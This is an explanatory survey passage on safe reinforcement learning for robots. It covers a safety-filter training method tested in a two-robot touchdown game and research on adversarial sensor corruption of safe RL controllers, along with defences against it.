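*Turning Safety into Competence* introduces Safety to Competence, a method that uses a safety filter instead of a cost budget. The method is tested in a touchdown game between two Go2 robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the opponent's line first, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. If the robots collide, the one moving faster towards the other is at fault.

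Training has two stages. The first leaves out the game and uses MAGICS to train a fallback policy and a safety critic against an opponent that only tries to make the robot fail. The policy and critic together form a robust Q-CBF filter. In the second stage, both robots learn to play the game with their filters on. In about 35% of the simulated games, they face stored policies from earlier in training, preferably ones they beat about half the time. The same filter stays on when the trained robot plays.

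A task policy trained this way learns how the filter will change its actions. The researchers noticed that feints and sudden turns appeared earlier in training than with other methods. They attribute this to the filter, which brakes or steadies the robot near danger and lets training focus on the game.

The theorem behind the method concerns *perfect* filters, which pass every safe action unchanged and replace every other action with a safe one. An action is safe if it keeps the robot in its robust safe set whatever the opponent does. The theorem also uses the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

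The theorem applies when both players have perfect filters, start in their robust safe sets and have reached a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game. Their filtered policies are then also a Nash equilibrium of the original game, as long as both players use only safe actions. Otherwise, a player could do better in the original game with another safe policy. The filter would pass all of that policy's actions unchanged, so the player could also do better with it in the filtered game, which contradicts the equilibrium.

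### Results against robots and a human

The researchers compared the method with four others in simulation: ending a training run at the first violation, penalising violations, and the budget-based methods CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. They also tested each of the four with the same filter added after training. The robots played the symmetric touchdown game and a version in which one robot attacks and the other defends. The table shows how often each method won and how often it avoided a violation. Each method played 31,200 games in each version.

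| Method | Wins, symmetric | Safe, symmetric | Wins, attack and defence | Safe, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to Competence | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination, filter added | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Penalty, filter added | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
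| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| CPO, filter added | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, filter added | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

Adding the filter after training made most policies safer, but three of the four then won less often in the attack-and-defence game. These policies had not learned to play with a filter, so they kept proposing unsafe actions and the filter kept interrupting them.

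The researchers measured how easily each method could be exploited in the symmetric game by calculating the net win rate of the method's strongest opponent in the tournament, which is the share of games the opponent won minus the share it lost. The rate was 0.11 against Safety to Competence and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the other methods. If there were no draws, a rate of 0.11 would mean that the opponent won 55.5% of the games.

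A real Go2 then played the attack-and-defence game against a human, with ten trials in each role. To succeed, the attacker had to reach the line and the defender had to hold out until time ran out.

| Method | Successful attacks | Safe when attacking | Successful defences | Safe when defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to Competence | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
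| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

CPO was safe in every defence trial because its robot wandered across the field and never challenged the human. Safety to Competence had the most successes in both roles, but in defence it had only one more than early termination. With only ten trials, the 95% confidence intervals for its true safe rate are wide, at 44% to 97% in attack and 55% to almost 100% in defence.

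### Why the theorem guarantees more than the robot delivers

With perfect filters, a robot that starts in its robust safe set never breaks its limits. In the symmetric simulated game, the trained robot broke them in 10% of games. Its filter uses a learned safety value, whose errors matter most in the close encounters that a skilled opponent tends to force. The filter also searches for a permitted action for a fixed number of steps and switches to the fallback policy if it finds none, so it may override the task policy unnecessarily.

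The theorem also assumes that both players are at an equilibrium, but the training method doesn't guarantee this. The net win rate of 0.11 measures only how well the best opponent in the tournament did. An adversary trained against the finished robot might do much better, as happened with the gameplay filter.

Human opponents can take unsafe actions. Suppose an attacker can dive for the line, which wins the game 80% of the time and ends in a fall the other 20%. The dive has a net win rate of 0.6, but the theorem doesn't cover it because it isn't a safe action. Safety to Competence still did well against the tournament opponents that had no filters, but that result applies only to those particular opponents.

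The robust safe set may be empty for some opponents. The safety margin in the game includes the distance between the robots, regardless of who is at fault for a collision. If a faster opponent can force contact from every position on a small field, no starting state is robustly safe, so the theorem covers none. The robot can still win under the fault rule, but the rule doesn't prevent the collision. The researchers describe guarantees for imperfect filters and policies as an open problem.

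### When the opponent corrupts the sensors

An opponent who interferes with a sensor makes the policy act on a false observation $\tilde s$ without changing the robot's true state $s$. Researchers usually assume a maximum size for the error, $\lVert \tilde s - s \rVert \le \epsilon$.

A safety filter that uses the same sensor is also affected, as in the earlier example of the double integrator with a wrong speed reading.

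Liu and colleagues tested budget-based policies on six simulated tasks in which a car, a drone or a four-legged "ant" had to move between boundaries or in a circle. They then trained new policies on corrupted observations, raising the maximum error gradually so that the agent could still learn. The table gives the average safety cost per run and the reward lost through this *adversarial training* when the sensors worked normally. The last two cost columns give the cost under the worst of three types of deliberate corruption.

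| Task | Ordinary training, true observations | Ordinary training, corrupted | Adversarial training, corrupted | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.2 | 184.1 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone, run | 0.0 | 79.0 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant, run | 1.3 | 120.7 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circle | 1.3 | 89.2 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone, circle | 4.6 | 29.0 | 6.8 | 49% |
| Ant, circle | 4.5 | 80.6 | 5.7 | 34% |

Some of the most harmful corruptions did not reduce the reward. In the car's running task, the ordinary policy's reward rose from 561 to 625 while its cost rose from 0.2 to 184. The best safe policy earns the most reward possible within the cost budget, so any policy that earns more must exceed the budget. An operator who monitors only reward could mistake such an attack for an improvement, so safety costs need separate monitoring.

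A common defence in ordinary reinforcement learning is to train the policy to choose similar actions for true and slightly false observations. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this cut the car's cost in the running task from 184 to about 14, but it didn't help the ant.

They also prove a bound that shows why smooth policies are harder to mislead. If one observation is false, the expected discounted cost rises by at most

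$$2L\epsilon\, C_m \left(p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

Here $L$ measures how strongly the policy reacts to a change in its input, $C_m$ is the highest cost of a single step, and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. A policy that ignores its input has $L = 0$, so an opponent cannot mislead it, but it also cannot react to real danger.

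For $\gamma = 0.99$, $C_m = 1$, $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, one false observation can add about 9.9 to the cost, out of a possible total of 100. With the same values, Liu and colleagues' bound for a whole run of false observations exceeds 20,000, which is too large to be informative. For that bound to rule out an increase of more than 1, $L\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.00005. The evidence that adversarial training works is therefore experimental. Liu and colleagues trained and tested with the same maximum error, and they warn that the training takes a lot of computation and may be unstable on complex tasks.

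### Later defences

*Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, presents a defence against an opponent who alters the agent's actions. The method first trains an adversary to break the safety limits as often as possible. It then trains a safety policy to behave as differently from the adversary as it can while steering the agent towards safer states. The safety policy takes over when the adversary's critic rates the task policy's action as too dangerous.

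A run that ends in a violation halfway through still scores 50% for safety, so their average score of over 75% doesn't mean that 75% of runs were safe. Their proof also assumes that every state has a safe action available, so it doesn't cover an agent already outside the feasible region. The two policies can alternate without making progress, which the researchers consider a safe temporary state until a human operator arrives. An opponent could cause this deliberately, much as the attacker in San Francisco kept the taxi from leaving.

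Keeping a controller's design secret is not a sufficient defence. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) finds that safe reinforcement learning controllers remain vulnerable to false observations even when the attacker has no access to their internals.

Earlier defences mostly treat the error at each step as independent of the others, but an opponent can build up an error gradually. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, address this with a critic that estimates the worst-case cost without training an attacker:

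$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} Q_c(s',a')\Big]$$

The set $\Omega(s')$ contains every action the policy might choose in the next state $s'$ if its observation were wrong by up to $\epsilon$. The maximum over these actions allows the worst error at every step, so it also covers errors that build up over time, as long as no single error exceeds $\epsilon$. The training formula printed in the paper doesn't match this definition, because it takes a minimum over these actions, which would estimate the best case.

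TCRL also trains the policy so that its past rewards are less useful for predicting its future ones, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn how to lower them. On four tasks, Xu and colleagues report safety costs up to 191 times lower than with other methods under such attacks, and rewards up to 1.34 times as high. The 191-fold figure is a best case, and a ratio doesn't show whether the remaining cost was within the budget. Their theorem concerns the estimated cost of a fixed policy, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find a safe policy.

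The reward lost in Liu and colleagues' tests is another target for improvement. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (January 2026) presents a method for self-driving cars that applies its robustness constraint only to training examples with an attack. This is meant to make the car more cautious under attack without worsening its driving the rest of the time.
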